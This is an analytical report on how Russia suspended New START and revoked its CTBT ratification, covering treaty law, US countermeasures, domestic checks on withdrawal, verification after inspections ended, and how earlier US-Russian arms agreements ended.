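Russia notified the United States of the suspension on 28 February 2023 and stopped sending treaty data and notifications the same day, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). The United States objected in a diplomatic note on 14 March, calling the suspension invalid. If Russia had followed Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it could not have suspended the treaty before 28 May, and the American objection would have obliged it to seek a settlement first.

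That three-month wait is as long as the notice New START required for withdrawal, so a suspension that followed the procedure would have given the United States as much warning as a withdrawal. Russia acted faster by skipping the procedure. It is less certain that Russia owed the United States this procedure, because the United States had never joined the convention and the three-month period has a weaker claim to be customary law than the grounds for suspension do.

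Suspension also spared Russia the statement of extraordinary events that withdrawal required, and let it avoid inspections while the treaty still capped American forces. It gave Russia something to bargain with, too. The Foreign Ministry said the suspension could be reversed if Washington made honest efforts towards "general de-escalation", which Parsie reads as an attempt to use the treaty to change American policy on Ukraine.

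During a valid suspension, Article 72 releases both parties from performing the treaty but bars them from doing anything that would obstruct its resumption. *Implications of the New START Suspension*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, suggests that this rule guided Russia and might keep it from deploying more weapons than the treaty allowed. Self-interest explains Russia's pledge to stay under the limits at least as well, because Russia could hardly expect the United States to observe them if it exceeded them itself.

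The convention does not limit how long a suspension can last or exempt any part of a treaty from suspension. Fordham International Law Journal's *Treaties in Limbo* notes that the UN lawyers who drafted the convention's rules regarded suspension as an exceptional and temporary way to preserve a treaty until the parties resumed it. Russia's suspension of New START ended only when the treaty expired. The article recommends that future arms control agreements limit how long a party may suspend them and require some basic verification to continue during disputes.

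### Why Washington chose countermeasures

Russia's refusal of inspections gave the United States a strong case of its own under Article 60 for suspending or terminating New START, since inspections were essential to the treaty. The United States could also have invoked the withdrawal clause, but Gottemoeller and Brown did not think the Russian suspension was an extraordinary event that jeopardised American supreme interests. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) quotes that judgement in a paper arguing that a government unwilling to punish non-compliance would do better to give up arms control altogether.

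The Biden administration responded with countermeasures. Johnson (2025), in *Sealing Pandora's Box*, traces the legal basis for these to Article 49 of the UN's draft articles on state responsibility, which lets an injured state stop performing its own obligations to induce the other state to comply. Johnson considers the American measures "arguably legal". The administration told Russia about them beforehand.

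By using countermeasures, the United States could withhold data and still maintain that the 1,550-warhead limit bound Russia. If it had suspended the whole treaty under Article 60, Article 72 would have released Russia as well as the United States from that limit. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* quotes a senior official as saying that the United States could act "without actually suspending the treaty ourselves".

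Besides withholding data and notifications, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew in June 2023, refused their pending applications and cancelled the standing clearances for their aircraft. It also withheld telemetry, the flight data that missiles transmit during test launches. Withholding telemetry may not have needed a legal justification, because the treaty required the two sides to exchange it only for an agreed number of launches, and they had agreed on none.

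The visa measure was more awkward for the United States, which had until then answered Russia's complaint about travel by pointing out that Russian inspectors held valid visas. After June they no longer held them, although by then Russia had been refusing American inspections for ten months.

### Revoking the CTBT ratification

The law of treaties has detailed rules on suspension but almost none on revoking a ratification. David Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown, examined revocation in *Russia, the CTBT, and International Law* (2023) as the Russian bill was becoming law. He begins by ruling out the CTBT's exit clause. That clause, like the rest of the treaty, does not operate until the treaty enters into force, so Russia could not have used it and did not owe the six months' notice it requires.

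The next place to look is Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, which covers the time before a treaty enters into force. It forbids acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it applies to two groups of states:

- A state that has signed but not ratified has this duty until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.
- A state that has ratified has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed".

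Russia belonged to the second group until November 2023. It might have argued that, after 27 years, the treaty's entry into force had been unduly delayed. In the explanation attached to its law, Russia came close to this argument, complaining that the United States had for many years declared that Congress would not support ratification. But Russia presented this as an imbalance between the two countries' obligations and did not invoke undue delay. Koplow concludes that the convention gave Russia no mechanism for un-ratifying. He finds the authority in practice instead, since the UN Secretary-General, the depositary for most multilateral treaties, has occasionally let a state rescind a ratification.

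Koplow thinks it unlikely that Russia had in effect cancelled its signature too, a step that would have freed it to test. Putin had said he wanted parity with the United States, which was a signatory. Russia also confirmed in its letter to the Secretary-General that it remained a signatory, which supports Koplow's view. On this reading, Russia moved from the second group to the first and still may not test. The five recognised nuclear powers declared in 2016 that a nuclear test would defeat the CTBT's object and purpose, and the Security Council endorsed their statement.

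Revoking its CTBT ratification may even have closed a loophole. As a ratifier, Russia could have claimed that the long delay in the treaty's entry into force had ended its duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Signatories cannot use that excuse under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. To end the duty, they have to declare openly that they will not join.

*An Assessment of Russia's Withdrawal from the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Lieber Institute, 2024), by the US military lawyer Ted Richard, instead equates de-ratifying with withdrawing "by the terms of the Vienna Convention". It does not cite an article of the convention. If Russia had withdrawn from the CTBT altogether, it would be hard to see why it still owed a signatory's duty.

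The convention's definitions support Koplow's reading. Under them, only a state for which the treaty is in force is a "party", so in 2023 Russia was not yet a party to the CTBT and had nothing to withdraw from. Article 68 lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but the convention has no equivalent rule for revoking a ratification. The practical disagreement is small, because Richard also concludes that the revocation changed little.

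The remaining duty under Article 18 may be narrow. Bradley (2007), in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution*, argues from the drafting history that the article forbids only acts that would substantially undermine the parties' ability to comply with the treaty, or benefit from it, after ratification. A single test might be permissible by that standard, since other states could still join and obey the ban. The 2016 statement makes this narrow reading hard to defend for the five states that issued it.

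A signatory can also easily end its duty under Article 18. In 2002 the Bush administration ended the American duty toward the treaty creating the International Criminal Court by sending a letter to the UN Secretary-General. It never sent one for the CTBT, but Bradley cites a 2005 written answer to the Senate in which Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said that the United States "will not become a party to it". It is debatable whether this statement was clear enough to end the American duty, particularly as the Biden administration later supported the treaty. Russia or the United States could remove any doubt by sending a letter, without a notice period, so Article 18 gives other states much less protection than the CTBT's exit clause would.

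### Who can stop a government from leaving

Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from using its own law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty, so the Russian statute suspending New START did not make the suspension lawful internationally. Domestic law still matters because it determines whether anyone at home can delay a leader who wants to leave a treaty.

On paper, Russian law gives parliament a large role. The 1995 law on international treaties requires a statute to ratify or suspend an arms control treaty. A 2020 article in Russia in Global Affairs describes how Russia ratified New START. President Medvedev sent the treaty to the lower house in May 2010 with a 315-page file. A committee recommended approval in July, but the house then delayed the bill to keep pace with the US Senate. When a Senate committee attached statements on missile defence and other matters, the Russian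 committee reopened its own bill to add amendments. After three readings, Medvedev signed the law in January 2011.

In 2023 the lower house adopted the suspension bill one day after receiving it. It had taken eight months to approve the treaty itself, though much of that time was a deliberate wait for the US Senate. The difference still shows that parliament's pace depended on what the president wanted. In 2020 Russian officials had warned that extending New START would need ratification and could take months, yet the extension was complete two weeks after Biden took office.

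Parliament left any decision to resume New START to the president, as it had in 2007 when it suspended the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. Putin could therefore have returned to New START without another vote, which would have made a settlement easier. But parliament also gave up its say over how long the suspension lasted.

In the United States, by contrast, the Senate is independent of the president and can refuse consent to a treaty, but the Constitution has no provision for leaving one. When President Carter gave a year's notice to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued. They won in the district court and lost on appeal. The appeals court reasoned in part that the Senate's role in making treaties does not imply a role in ending them, much as presidents may dismiss officials whom the Senate has confirmed. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without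 deciding who was right.

Presidents have continued to withdraw from treaties on their own authority. The first Trump administration withdrew from at least twelve major agreements, including five treaties the Senate had approved, according to *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023). Some scholars want the courts to change this. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* defends a "mirror principle", under which a president would need the same kind of legislative participation to leave an agreement as the country needed to enter it. Ratification would then slow an American exit, which it does not do under present practice.

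Congress has tried to protect one treaty, the NATO treaty, by statute. Since 2023 the law has forbidden the president to suspend, terminate or withdraw from it without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) explains. Because the law covers suspension, a president could not lawfully use suspension to avoid the restriction, as Russia used it to avoid New START's withdrawal clause. It is uncertain whether the law would hold. *The Runaway Presidential Power over Diplomacy* records that executive branch lawyers have already rejected a congressional notice requirement for leaving a treaty with Russia because, they argued, diplomacy belongs to the president.

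Legislators also do not always want to slow an exit. Johnson notes that after Russia suspended New START, Republican senators introduced a bill declaring that the United States should withdraw from the treaty.

Verdier and Versteeg examined the law of 101 countries between 1815 and 2013 in *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal*. In many countries, the executive once controlled both making treaties and withdrawing from them, but the study found a sustained trend towards involving parliaments in making them. Many countries let the executive conclude some binding agreements alone, usually under significant constraints. Cope, Verdier and Versteeg (2021) expanded the dataset to 108 countries in *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law*.

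A legislature that must approve joining a treaty does not always have a say in leaving it, as the American case shows. In South Africa, however, parliament's rights delayed a withdrawal. The government gave notice in October 2016 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court (ICC), and an opposition party sued. Four months later, the High Court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval first, and the government revoked its notice. The constitution did not mention treaty withdrawal, so the judges relied on the separation of powers. They had time to act because leaving the ICC takes a year. New START's three-month notice period would have ended before the ruling.

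A legislature is therefore likely to slow an exit if the law requires its approval, if it and the courts are independent of the government, and if the treaty's notice period gives them time to intervene. Russia met only the first condition. Even an independent parliament would have acted late, because the government had refused inspections and cancelled the commission's meeting months earlier without a vote.

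### What the Senate's conditions secured

When the Senate approved New START in December 2010, it secured continuing oversight of the treaty by requiring the executive to report by 31 January each year. The executive had to certify that Russia was complying or detail how it was not, and assess whether a strategic imbalance endangered American interests. It also had to certify that neither side's methods of converting weapons had created ambiguities that could defeat the treaty's purpose, or list the Russian procedures that remained unclear. Senators thus anticipated the kind of dispute Russia later raised about American equipment.

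Other conditions, which NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't* lists, obliged the executive to:

- tell the Senate of any sign that Russia planned to break out of the central limits
- certify each year that American satellites and other sensors were good enough to monitor compliance
- brief senators before and after each session of the consultative commission
- report each year on Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons

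Russia's suspension did not end these duties. The executive still had to report on Russian compliance in January 2024 and January 2025, and it published unclassified versions of the reports. It also had to state in them whether Russian non-compliance threatened national security. Parsie points out that finding such a threat would have justified withdrawing.

The conditions lapsed when New START expired in February 2026. NTI wants Congress to fill part of the gap through the annual defence bill, by requiring assessments of the cost and the likely Russian and Chinese responses before any increase in American forces above the old limits. Senators can make reporting a condition of their consent to a treaty. For an executive agreement or a political commitment, Congress would have to impose similar duties by statute, which a president can veto.

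## What monitoring showed after Russia stopped cooperating

Russia's suspension of New START ended the verification that let the United States check whether Russia was observing the treaty's central limits. The two governments disagreed about whether Russia was still legally obliged to observe those limits. The United States also had to determine, without Russian help, whether Russia was in fact keeping to them.

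### Force numbers before and after the suspension

Both governments declared their forces as of 1 March and 1 September each year. In its last declaration, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the cap. The table shows how both countries' totals changed in the two years before the suspension, and what followed in March 2023.

| Date | Russian warheads | Russian deployed missiles and bombers | Russian launchers and bombers, all | US warheads | US deployed missiles and bombers |
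|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 1,456 | 517 | 767 | 1,357 | 651 |
| September 2021 | 1,458 | 527 | 742 | 1,389 | 665 |
| March 2022 | 1,474 | 526 | 761 | 1,515 | 686 |
| September 2022 | 1,549 | 540 | 759 | 1,420 | 659 |
| March 2023 | not provided | not provided | not provided | 1,419 | 662 |

Russia's warhead total barely changed for a year and then rose by 75 in the six months to September 2022. A jump of that size is not suspicious in itself, since the American total rose by 126 and then fell by 95 in the year to September 2022. A missile's warheads count only while the missile is deployed, so a total can change when a submarine enters or leaves long-term maintenance. But the American total stayed more than 34 warheads below the cap throughout these two years, while Russia's was only one below it in September 2022.

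Russia has declared no totals since. The United States also stopped sharing its data, although the US State Department (2025) said in its annual arms control compliance review that American forces remained within the central limits.

### What the State Department found

American doubts about Russia's compliance with the warhead cap predate the suspension. In its report on 2022, released three weeks before Putin's announcement, the State Department said it could not determine that Russia had stayed within the cap throughout the year. It blamed the lack of inspections, the Arms Control Association reported. The department thought that Russia was probably under the cap at the end of 2022 and that any excess earlier in the year was not militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It recorded this as a concern but did not find that Russia had broken the cap.

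Russia then stopped sending data as well. FAS notes that successive U.S. State Department reports after the suspension found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. In its report on 2024, the department expressed "high confidence" in that finding. It also judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead cap for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. The department could not certify that Russia had complied and called the matter a serious compliance concern.

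The department raised this concern with Moscow several times. In December 2024 Russia reaffirmed that it intended to keep to the limits, but declined to discuss the question or provide any information. The department nevertheless concluded that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security and that there was no dangerous strategic imbalance.

Monitoring without Russian cooperation could therefore rule out a large build-up in 2024 but not a small one. If the United States wanted the cap in order to have warning of a large change in the balance, it still had that warning, but it could no longer know whether Russia was honouring the exact number.

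The report on 2025 was due five days before the treaty expired, but the State Department does not appear to have published it. NTI points out that when these reports ended, the public lost a regular source of information on trends in Russia's nuclear forces.

The nearest substitute for 2025 is DiNanno's (2026) Geneva speech, in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. He complained of "serial Russian violations" and of the many Russian weapons that New START did not cover, but he did not accuse Russia of exceeding the central limits. He was arguing that the treaty had served the United States badly, so he had good reason to mention a clear breach. The omission suggests that the United States had no strong evidence of one, or none it was willing to make public.

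### Counting launchers and counting warheads

Satellite images show only the outside of objects, but that is enough to count launchers. Missile silos are fixed and take a long time to build. Missile submarines return to port, where analysts can count the hatches over their launch tubes, and bombers are parked on airfields. Truck-mounted missiles are harder to follow because they move, but they operate from known bases, and analysts can compare images taken over weeks or months.

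In *After the New START Treaty* (2025), the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control specialists, concluded that each side could probably monitor the limits of 700 and 800 with its own satellites and other sensors. The commission was less confident about monitoring the warhead cap without notifications and inspections.

Warheads are harder to count because they sit under a cover at the tip of a missile, which is itself inside a silo, a submarine's launch tube or a canister. A missile with three warheads looks the same from above as one of the same type with six, much as a data centre looks the same whatever its computers are running.

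Flight tests help a little, since radars and other sensors can observe how many objects a missile releases. But a test shows how many warheads a type of missile can carry, while the treaty limited how many were actually loaded. The two numbers can differ widely. For example, FAS believes Russia loaded several types of missile below capacity to meet the New START limits.

New START dealt with this problem by combining declarations with inspections. Every six months, Russia declared the number of warheads at each missile or submarine base. When American inspectors arrived at a base, Russia also gave them a list of how many re-entry vehicles each deployed missile there was carrying. The inspectors checked the list by counting the re-entry vehicles on one missile. Between the six-monthly declarations, Russia notified the United States which missiles had entered or left deployment, so the United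 States could adjust its estimate of the total.

The declared total for a base limited what the hosts could plausibly say about individual missiles, and because inspectors chose which missile to check, lying about any one of them was risky. After the suspension, the United States had neither the base totals nor the lists, and the U.S. State Department said it had lost the baseline for its assessments. The last declaration also became less useful as Russia serviced and replaced missiles. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) predicted that confidence about warheads would decline over time while confidence about launchers would stay fairly high.

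National technical means still provided some information about warheads. According to FAS, the American suspicion that Russia had briefly exceeded the cap in 2024 came from them. A large increase would be much easier to notice than a small one, because crews would have to move hundreds of warheads out of storage, open many silos and bring submarines into port. This is probably why the State Department could be so confident about large-scale activity, though the department keeps the details in a classified annex.

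### How small errors add up

A hypothetical calculation shows why the remaining uncertainty matters so much near a cap. The numbers are not an estimate of Russia's forces. Suppose a country deploys 500 missiles and analysts believe they carry an average of three warheads each, or 1,500 in total.

| True average per missile | True total | Compared with a cap of 1,550 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1,500 | 50 below |
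| 3.1 | 1,550 | at the cap |
| 3.25 | 1,625 | 75 above |
| 3.5 | 1,750 | 200 above |

An average of 3.1 means that one missile in ten carries one more warhead than the analysts thought, and that small error uses up the whole margin of 50. Russia's last declaration put it one warhead under the cap, so two extra warheads on one missile would have broken the cap.

The error in the total warhead count depends heavily on whether the errors for individual missiles run in the same direction. If analysts misjudge each of 500 missiles independently, typically by half a warhead either way, most of the errors cancel out, and the total is typically off by 0.5 × √500, or about 11 warheads. But if they are wrong about a whole type of missile, and 100 missiles each carry one more warhead than they believe, the total is off by 100.

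The second kind of error is more dangerous, because armed forces may well load all missiles of one type with the same number of warheads. Inspections were best at correcting this kind of error, since counting the warheads on one missile of that type could reveal the mistake.

Inspections were worse at catching a few altered missiles in a large force. Suppose 50 of the 500 missiles each carried one undeclared warhead, and inspectors checked ten missiles a year at random, the most New START allowed. Their chance of finding at least one altered missile would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If only ten missiles were altered, the chance would fall to about 18 per cent.

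Even full cooperation would thus have left room for a small excess, and the State Department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about Russia's total in 2024. Sceptics of the treaty emphasise this weakness more, including the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2023), which called New START's verification the weakest since the SALT II treaty of 1979 and dismissed the State Department's reassurances about the limits as "wishful thinking".

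The criticism is fair for small numbers but not for large ones. FAS thinks Russia could add 600 to 700 warheads to its existing missiles, which is more than one extra warhead per missile across a force of 500. To leave them all undeclared, Russia would have needed false lists at nearly every base, and almost any inspection would have exposed the fraud.

### Why Russia may have kept to the limits

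Staying at or near the caps was in Russia's own interest, because a race would probably have favoured the United States. FAS estimates that the United States could double the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to 800 and realistically add another 400 to 500 to its submarines. That is more than Russia could add to its own missiles. The United States also has up to 800 weapons available for its bombers, although Russia could load hundreds on its bombers too.

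Analysts quoted by Bugos likewise expected the United States to end up with more deployable strategic warheads. They thought Russia would still have the larger total arsenal because of its shorter-range weapons.

Gottemoeller's warning that Russia could pull ahead quickly is compatible with these estimates, because Russia might add warheads sooner while the United States might add more in the end. A Russian planner looking beyond the first year or two would have reason to leave the caps in place. The Federation of American Scientists also noted in 2023 that both countries had planned their modernisation programmes assuming that neither would exceed the caps.

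Another explanation is that Russia was unable to exceed the limits. *Signal and Substance*, an analysis by the private intelligence consultancy Grey Dynamics, describes new Russian missiles arriving late, repeated test failures and a defence industry short of capacity. These problems help explain why Russia stayed so far below the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but not why it stayed near 1,550 warheads, because it could have added warheads to missiles it already had.

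More plausibly, Russia saw little need to exceed the warhead cap. New START left it free to expand other parts of its arsenal, and DiNanno listed the results: thousands of shorter-range weapons, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed torpedo. A government gives up less by keeping to a limit when it can build weapons the limit does not cover.

Russia may also have cheated in small ways. NIPP (2026) says that Russia had flouted New START's terms for years before it stopped implementing the treaty in 2023. That goes further than the American government's findings. Until January 2023, when it reported that Russia was refusing inspections, Washington had said that Russia was complying with the treaty.

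The finding for 2024 supports the possibility that Russia slightly exceeded the cap, but Russia could have done so without deciding to cheat. If it was still one warhead below the cap, one submarine returning from maintenance with loaded missiles could have put it over for a few weeks, until another missile or submarine left service. A government anxious to comply would have left more room, so Russia's closeness to the cap suggests that it was not very worried about small breaches, though it does not prove that any occurred.

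Self-interest and lack of need together best fit the record, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit in 2024. But the monitoring data cannot establish Russia's motive, because a force of about 1,550 warheads looks the same in satellite images whether its government is respecting a treaty, avoiding an arms race or spending its money on other weapons.

Separating these motives would require a period when the law and Russia's interests favored different behavior. Between 2023 and 2026 they mostly favored the same behavior, because Russia benefited from American restraint throughout. The expiry of New START was a partial test, since it ended any legal duty to observe the caps. The Congressional Research Service records that Russia then promised to observe them for as long as the United States did. That condition suggests that reciprocity mattered more to Moscow than the law did, but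 it is evidence only of what Russia promised, and outsiders now have even less information to check what Russia does.

### The test-ban network after the revocation

By contrast, Russia revoked its ratification of the CTBT but left the treaty's monitoring running. Ryabkov promised in October 2023 that Russia would "share its data and receive others' data", according to TASS's *Moratorium on nuclear tests remains*.

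The promise held for at least the first year. In December 2023, six weeks after the revocation, the last of Russia's 32 monitoring facilities to be installed, a seismic station at Yuzhno-Sakhalinsk in the Far East, was sending data to Vienna (CTBTO's *Russia's last global monitoring system station is installed, sending data*). The timing is limited evidence, because the project had taken 13 years and workers had finished installing the station in August. Better evidence came in November 2024, when Floyd told the German news agency dpa that 32 Russian stations were providing data (Ghana News Agency's *Russia cooperating with nuclear watchdogs despite ban treaty exit*).

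The best-known interruption happened before Russia revoked its ratification. On 8 August 2019, a rocket exploded during a test in northern Russia and released radiation. Two days later, the two nearest air-sampling stations went offline. According to calculations by Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, particles from the blast were about to reach them.

Russian officials blamed communication and network problems. Ryabkov added that sending such data was voluntary and that the accident was none of the CTBTO's business, according to The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion* (2019).

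Ratification was thus a poor guide to whether Russia shared its data. A better guide may be whether sharing harmed or benefited Russia. In 2019 the stations might have exposed details of a secret weapon. In ordinary times they reveal little that Russia wants to hide, and taking part in the network gives Russia other countries' data, including any trace of an American test. Two episodes are too few to establish this, however, and the 2019 failures may have been technical rather than deliberate.

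Russia could not expect to hide a larger nuclear test by switching off its monitoring stations. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to a CTBTO (2026) statement on 6 February, even though North Korea never signed the CTBT and hosts no stations.

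Monitoring is less conclusive for smaller explosions, as a dispute about China shows. DiNanno alleged in his February speech that China carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to muffle it. Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, put the event's magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

Floyd first replied that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February the CTBTO (2026) added that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. It said the events were far below the 500-tonne level and that the data could not establish their cause. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, writes that when the network reports no explosion, there may have been none, the explosion may have been too small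 for the network to detect, or analysts may have missed it.

An on-site inspection might resolve such a case, but the CTBT allows inspections only after it enters into force, and Russia's revocation set that back.

### Accusations of very low-yield tests

The longest-running American complaint about Russian testing concerns explosions that may be much smaller still. The CTBT sets a "zero-yield" standard, which prohibits any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction (Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*). In such a reaction, each splitting atom causes on average more than one other to split, so the reaction grows.

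Weapons laboratories may still use conventional explosives to compress nuclear material, as long as they don't start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The disputed experiments, sometimes called hydronuclear tests, briefly start such a reaction and release some nuclear energy, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026). Because that energy can be tiny, a distant seismometer may be unable to tell a permitted experiment from a forbidden one.

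The U.S. State Department's report on 2018 said that Russia had "probably" conducted nuclear weapons-related tests at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site, between 1995 and 2018. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency publicly made a similar charge in May 2019. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, neither gave details, and many experts doubted the charges.

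In 2020 the department stated more firmly that Russian experiments had produced nuclear yield, but admitted that it did not know how many supercritical experiments, "if any", Russia had conducted in 2019. The Biden administration found in 2022 that some Russian activities since 1996 had failed to meet the zero-yield standard. NIPP (2025) quotes both findings and argues that the accusation is right.

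Administrations of both parties reached the same conclusion, which counts in favour of the accusation, but they may have relied on the same classified intelligence. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* points out that nobody outside government has confirmed the charge. Russia denies it, and TASS adds that the CTBTO's preparatory commission confirmed Russia's compliance with the testing moratorium. But the CTBTO's network cannot reliably identify explosions below 500 tonnes, and the alleged tests may have been far smaller, so its data can neither confirm them nor rule them out.

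The public record shows no change after the revocation. In its April 2025 review, the US State Department identified no new problems with any country's testing moratorium during 2024, though it remained concerned about past Russian tests and the secrecy at Novaya Zemlya. It noted that unannounced Russian tests could also breach the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, a US-Russian agreement in force since 1990. That treaty caps underground tests at 150 kilotons, gives each side the right to monitor the other's tests, and requires advance notice so that they can do so.

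There is no public evidence that revoking the ratification changed what Russia does at its test site, whether or not the American accusations are true. If they are true, Russia probably violated the zero-yield standard while it was still a ratifying state, and ratification did not restrain it where others could not check. If they are false, Russia observed the standard before it ratified in 2000 and may still be observing it.

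Better access to the test sites could narrow the dispute even before the CTBT enters into force. Kimball (2025), director of the Arms Control Association, proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers start technical talks on ways to resolve concerns about very low-yield tests at former test sites. Russia, China and the United States would have to agree to any such measures, but none would have to ratify the treaty first.

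## How other arms agreements ended, with and without ratification

Russia had ratified both New START and the CTBT, so neither case shows how it would have treated an unratified agreement. But the United States and Russia (or the Soviet Union) have taken part in many other arms agreements, some ratified and some not, and eleven of them allow a rough comparison.

Four of the agreements were ratified treaties in force. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) capped tanks, artillery and aircraft. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory.

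Two more treaties never entered into force. SALT II (1979) set ceilings on missile launchers and bombers, and START II (1993) would have cut warhead numbers and banned land-based missiles that carry multiple warheads.

The other five never went to the Senate as treaties. The SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) froze the number of missile launchers for five years. In the presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each promised to withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons. Under the 2015 Iran deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The remaining two are the 1988 agreement on announcing missile launches and the voluntary moratoria on nuclear testing.

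| Agreement | Form | Verification | Notice to leave | Years observed | Who left first | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Ratified treaty | National technical means | 6 months | 1972–2002 | United States | Missile threats from other states and terrorists |
| INF Treaty | Ratified treaty | Inspections until 2001, then national technical means | 6 months | 1988–2019, with an alleged Russian breach | United States | The Russian breach |
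| Open Skies | Ratified treaty | The flights themselves | 6 months | 2002–2020 | United States | Russian restrictions on flights |
| CFE | Ratified treaty | Inspections and data exchanges | 150 days | 1992–2007 by Russia | Russia | NATO members had not ratified an updated version |
| SALT II | Signed, ratified by neither side | National technical means | 6 months, never in force | 1979–1986 | United States | Soviet violations |
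| START II | Approved by both legislatures, never in force | Inspections, never begun | 6 months, never in force | None | Russia | US exit from the ABM Treaty |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Executive agreement approved by Congress | National technical means | 6 months, until it expired in 1977 | 1972–1986 | United States | Soviet violations |
| 1988 launch notifications | Executive agreement | None of its own | 12 months | 1988 to now | Nobody | |
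| 1991 initiatives | Political commitments | None | None | 1991 to now, by Russia only in part | Nobody | |
| Testing moratoria | Political commitments | Seismic and other sensors | None | Early 1990s to now, disputed for Russia | Nobody | |
| Iran deal | Political commitment | International inspections | None | 2016–2018 by the United States | United States | The deal did not protect US security |

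None of the three surviving agreements is a ratified treaty. The agreements differ in many ways besides their legal form, so this count alone doesn't show that ratification is useless or even harmful.

### Ratified treaties in force

The United States left three of the four ratified treaties, each time giving the six months' notice the treaty required. With the INF Treaty, the notice protected Russia very little, because the first Trump administration suspended US obligations on the same day it announced the withdrawal, 2 February 2019. The administration said Russia had already broken the treaty.

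From 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range banned by the INF Treaty, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as its text provided, and the United States found the missile through its own intelligence. If the accusation is right, ratification did not stop Russia from secretly violating the treaty, and the treaty survived for another five years mainly because the United States was slow to leave. Russia also had a reason to cheat secretly instead of withdrawing, since the treaty still barred the United States from producing missiles of the same kind.

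The Trump administration left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, citing Russian limits on flights over Kaliningrad and near parts of Georgia. Russia left in 2021. The United States lost less by leaving than its European allies would have, because it could still photograph Russia by satellite.

The CFE treaty is the closest precedent for Russia's suspension of New START. Russia suspended it in December 2007, although the CFE treaty, like New START, had no suspension clause. According to the Lieber Institute article, Russia had never completed the required removal of its forces from Georgia and the Transnistria region of Moldova, and NATO members criticised the suspension but did not reciprocate at the time. Russia gave notice of withdrawal on 9 June 2023 and left on 7 November, almost sixteen years after the suspension and within a week of revoking its CTBT ratification.

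In July 2007, Moscow announced that it would suspend the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), and the suspension took effect 150 days later, the notice the treaty required for withdrawal. In 2023, when relations with the West were far worse, Russia suspended New START within a week of announcing it. Both were ratified treaties in force, so their legal form cannot explain the difference in warning time.

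### New START and the 1988 agreement on missile launches

When Russia suspended New START, it promised to keep observing the 1988 agreement. The Senate had approved New START and had never voted on the 1988 agreement, yet only the 1988 agreement survived. The two come closer than any other pair to a controlled comparison, because they had the same parties, covered some of the same missiles and were in force during the same war.

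The agreement, whose text the Federation of American Scientists hosts, requires each side to announce the launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched missile at least 24 hours ahead, with the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. For a submarine launch, a party need only give the launch area as a sea or a quarter of an ocean. The agreement took effect on the day it was signed and has no expiry date, but either party can end it with twelve months' written notice.

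An executive agreement therefore guarantees twelve months' warning of withdrawal, four times as much as New START did. Twelve months is not unusually long for an agreement that bypassed the Senate. The Obama administration joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, and the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2017) explains that its parties could not submit a notice of withdrawal until November 2019, three years after it took effect.

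The launch rule began as part of the START negotiations, in which the United States and the Soviet Union had both proposed it and drafted very similar language. In mid-May 1988 the United States suggested making it a separate agreement, according to a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988). The two countries signed it on 31 May, three years before they signed START.

*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) found no reported disruption of the launch notification agreement since 1988. Russia even notified the United States when it fired its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024. In August 2026 the Russian Foreign Ministry said it was still sending the United States launch notifications on a reciprocal basis, according to RT. Outsiders can't check this directly, because both governments keep the notifications confidential. Neither side has accused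 the other of stopping, so Alberque and colleagues infer that the exchange outlived New START.

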